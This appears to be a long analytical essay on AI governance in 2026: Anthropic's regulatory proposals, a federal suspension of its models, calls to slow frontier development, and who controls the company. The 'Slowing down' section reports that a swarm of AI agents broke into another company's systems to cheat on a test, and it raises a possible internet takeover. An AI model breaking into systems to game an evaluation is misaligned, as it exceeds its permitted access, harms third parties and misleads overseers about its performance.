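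Another weakness in the comparison with aircraft is that American regulators certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, whereas the framework would let a company release a model without waiting for the evaluator's approval. The company would publish its test results at release, and the evaluator would review its risk reports regularly, but a new model could be in use before any outsider had judged it.

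OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analysed it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan points out that OpenAI would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Khan calls Anthropic's plan "a sharply different answer", because it would let the government block or reverse a release. That power is something like a veto, but Anthropic's plan has no compulsory outside test before release, and a law modelled on aviation would need both the test and the veto.

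The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that this could remove working laws years before the federal system was ready. Anthropic says Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a law at least as strong as the framework, and then only on the matters that law covers.

Khan criticizes OpenAI partly because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. The same criticism applies to Anthropic, because these correspond to two of its four risk categories. The framework also doesn't define how large a "significant" risk is. An evaluator could at least test whether a model helps people with particular steps in a biological case, but the company and the evaluator might not agree on what to test in a case about loss of control.

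### The charge of regulatory capture

When the framework appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had been saying this for some time. He accuses the company of regulatory capture, or frightening the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

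In August the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the criticism. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He pointed to the exemptions for companies with lower revenue or training costs. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in line for approval while China carried on, and that AI was "too powerful to centralize". Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, sides with Amodei. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

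The exemptions are a good but incomplete answer to concerns about small companies. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million revenue thresholds in such bills spare them the burden. Khan says audits and evaluations under OpenAI's plan would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to join the leading group. Anthropic's plan is clearer about when its requirements would start to apply, but a growing company would still become subject to them.

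Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be a bigger difficulty. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for them. Yet the framework has no separate provision for them, and one of its remedies is to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic can do that because it controls access to the computers that run its models. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a large open-weight developer would have to be much surer of its model before release than Anthropic would. Sacks's charge is most plausible for open-weight models, even if Anthropic did not intend this effect.

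Some critics who want more regulation are suspicious too. Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Anthropic gains an advantage over its rivals by asking the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does. Karpf prefers the approach of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. Anthropic's possible advantage is a reason for lawmakers to get advice on the details from somebody else. It does not show that the rules are bad, since safety rules are usually cheaper for a careful company to follow than for a careless one, and that is partly their purpose.

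### What the government did in June

On 2 June, shortly before the essay appeared, the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI. It created a voluntary process for companies to work with the government before releasing frontier models. Amodei welcomed the order and asked the government to do more.

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the government blocked two of its models by another route. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with added safeguards. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

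The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details, that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without one. The company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this order did not follow such a process. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was unsympathetic, saying that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

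The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

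On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the export controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter described by DW.

The episode is a good argument for a proper law, since the order had almost none of the safeguards in the framework. No independent evaluator had published a finding, no court had approved the order, and Anthropic said that it did not cover comparable models. But the framework would not prevent another such order, because its safeguards would bind the new agency and leave the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. An administration that found the new procedure too slow could still use those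 powers to issue an order by letter.

### Slowing down

On 28 July, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement asking Washington to help build the means to slow AI development in a way that others could verify (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

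Six weeks later Amodei did ask, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about how a dangerous one would behave.

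Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman soon committed OpenAI to the first step and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

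The second step might need the government to waive antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a few dominant companies that agree to slow down may also be agreeing not to compete. The risk would be smaller if a public body set the terms and the companies had to publish them.

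Anthropic took a first step in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic may ask for narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf had already objected that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff beside them earn will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. METR's right to publish partly answers him, since a critical report could embarrass Anthropic even if METR cannot give it orders. But no law stops Anthropic from withdrawing the access, which is presumably why Amodei wants governments to make such access compulsory.

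International commitments were looser. Anthropic, nine other companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, notes that they set no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. The White House had agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

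On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would go further than the June framework. Besides risk assessments and audits, it would require embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and set "speed limits" on AI systems that improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The shorter wait suggests how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be while its competitors are free to carry on. By early December, Congress had not made any such wait compulsory or given an agency the power to block a dangerous model.

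## Who controls Anthropic itself?

No American agency can yet block a dangerous model, so much of the restraint on Anthropic has to come from inside the company. Amodei, who trusts neither governments nor companies alone with powerful AI, doubts that ordinary corporate governance can provide it. Shareholders elect an ordinary company's directors and can sue them for neglecting shareholders' interests, but an AI company could do its worst damage to people who own no shares. Anthropic tries to address this through its legal form and through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who choose most of its directors.

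### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

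Being a public benefit corporation could matter in a takeover. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

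But they would not have had to refuse. The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. Anthropic concedes much of this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains that the legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone except shareholders. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". There is little precedent, because the few public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic.

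### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 to give directors that missing accountability. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds a special share, Class T, which has no economic value but lets it elect a majority of the board. This power grew in stages. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that the Trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

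The Trust soon lost its majority. One of its directors resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled the seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others: Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by holders of preferred shares. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so the trustees' delay gave him the deciding vote in most disputes for several months, even though the Trust was entitled to control the board.

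Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four trustees at the time. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

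The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and a trustee who hopes to join management has a reason to avoid conflict with it. A mandatory waiting period between the two positions would remove this doubt.

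Trustees also advise the company's leaders but have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). The company has to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trustees can block important decisions. On loops's reading, they would probably have to do so through their directors.

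### Votes after the share offering

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5 billion worth. The buyers got very little control. The October filing divides the company's common stock into five classes, which work as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
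| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of the directors whom the Trust does not choose |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
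| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not depend on how much of the company they own. The seven founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and they would keep control after doing so. Issuing more shares does not dilute their vote either.

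The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Their special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The board will then split into three sets of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust should become much more powerful once the founders have gone.

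### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees concluded that Amodei was taking reckless risks, and wanted directors who would replace him.

The trustees would first have to agree among themselves. Three of the four in office would make a majority, though the trust agreement might require more. The Trust could then use its Class T share to remove any of the directors it elects who supported Amodei, and elect others. Public shareholders would have no vote on this, and the founders' 50.1% would not count.

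However, employees might have a say. Anthropic's filing gives the Trust authority over these seats only "generally". According to reports before the offering, a board committee can refuse some of the Trust's choices and put them to a vote of employees. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If they can do so in this case, the trustees could not appoint directors whom the founders and employees jointly opposed.

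If the new directors took their seats, the board would vote on Amodei's dismissal. The Trust's four directors could win four to three even if every director elected by the founders opposed them, but all four would have to vote together. With a seat empty, as it was in October, the vote could be tied. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He clearly would have one over his own job, so the motion would presumably fail.

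Amodei could lose the job but stay on the board, because the founders' share decides who fills the other three seats. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share. If they could not agree, its votes would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public shareholders, who normally can't change the outcome, would decide it.

The staff could also undo the dismissal without a formal vote. When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect something similar unless they could convince the staff that Amodei had done something seriously wrong. No government would have a vote or veto at any point.

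### A check on whom?

Anthropic says the structure lets it pursue its mission without giving in to investors, and it does this well where votes are concerned. The company warns Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Investors used to look more dangerous to the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch, 2024) argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and an academic paper that Fortune (2026) described in June still found that a supermajority of investors could end it. After the offering, outside investors can't win an ordinary vote against united founders.

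Anthropic's spending commitments also put it under commercial pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand before the offering. Some of the money comes from its suppliers. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion worth. With bills that large, Anthropic has to keep selling more AI, whoever elects its directors, and a trustee who favoured a long delay would have to explain how to pay those bills.

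The structure does less to address Amodei's other worry, private power itself. He fears AI partly because it means fewer people have to cooperate in an abuse. At Anthropic, four founders can control the general vote and three board seats, and a few trustees choose the other four directors. That is better than at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes, but it is still very few people, and none of them answers to voters or a public body.

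A defender could reply that public appointment would be worse. If a president could name trustees, an administration that wanted Claude for surveillance could have changed the board instead of fighting the company in court. I find this a persuasive objection to presidential appointees, but there are other ways to bring in outsiders. Courts, universities or bodies representing the public could each nominate a trustee, so that no single institution controlled the Trust. Letting trustees choose their successors protects them from the government and investors, but if they grow too close to management, outsiders have no simple way to replace them.

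Secrecy makes the Trust harder to judge. In early October neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that apparently binds the Trust was public. loops argued that Anthropic should publish both, because the voting agreement might limit which directors the trustees can appoint. The filing later that month revealed much more about how the Trust fits into the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the filing also showed Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The filing provided for a future in which the Trust's share no longer exists or belongs to somebody else. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but those give them wide discretion.

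The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. By contrast, the Trust had chosen both of the directors who made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

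The Trust is not known to have ever overruled Anthropic's management. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, or changed some of them in private. Outsiders can't tell which, but the Trust could help by publishing its disagreements.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's promises about its own conduct are easier to test. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, the company dropped this unilateral commitment. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

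That may well be true, and the same reasoning later led Amodei to ask for a coordinated slowdown. But competitors were always likely to carry on, so a promise to pause unilaterally had little value unless it applied even if they did. The Trust could not have outvoted management on the change because its appointees did not yet have a majority on the board.

The October filing took a similar position. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic warns it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

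On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who had earlier called Amodei's entente a suicide race. They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge.

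Anthropic generally answers this charge by saying that leaving the race would not stop it, and that a company at the front can push for rules that bind everyone. It has also unilaterally accepted some disadvantages, including its 14-day wait and its training delay. Those steps are evidence against the claim that it will never slow down unless others do. But they are much smaller than the pause it once promised, and Anthropic's leaders can end them.
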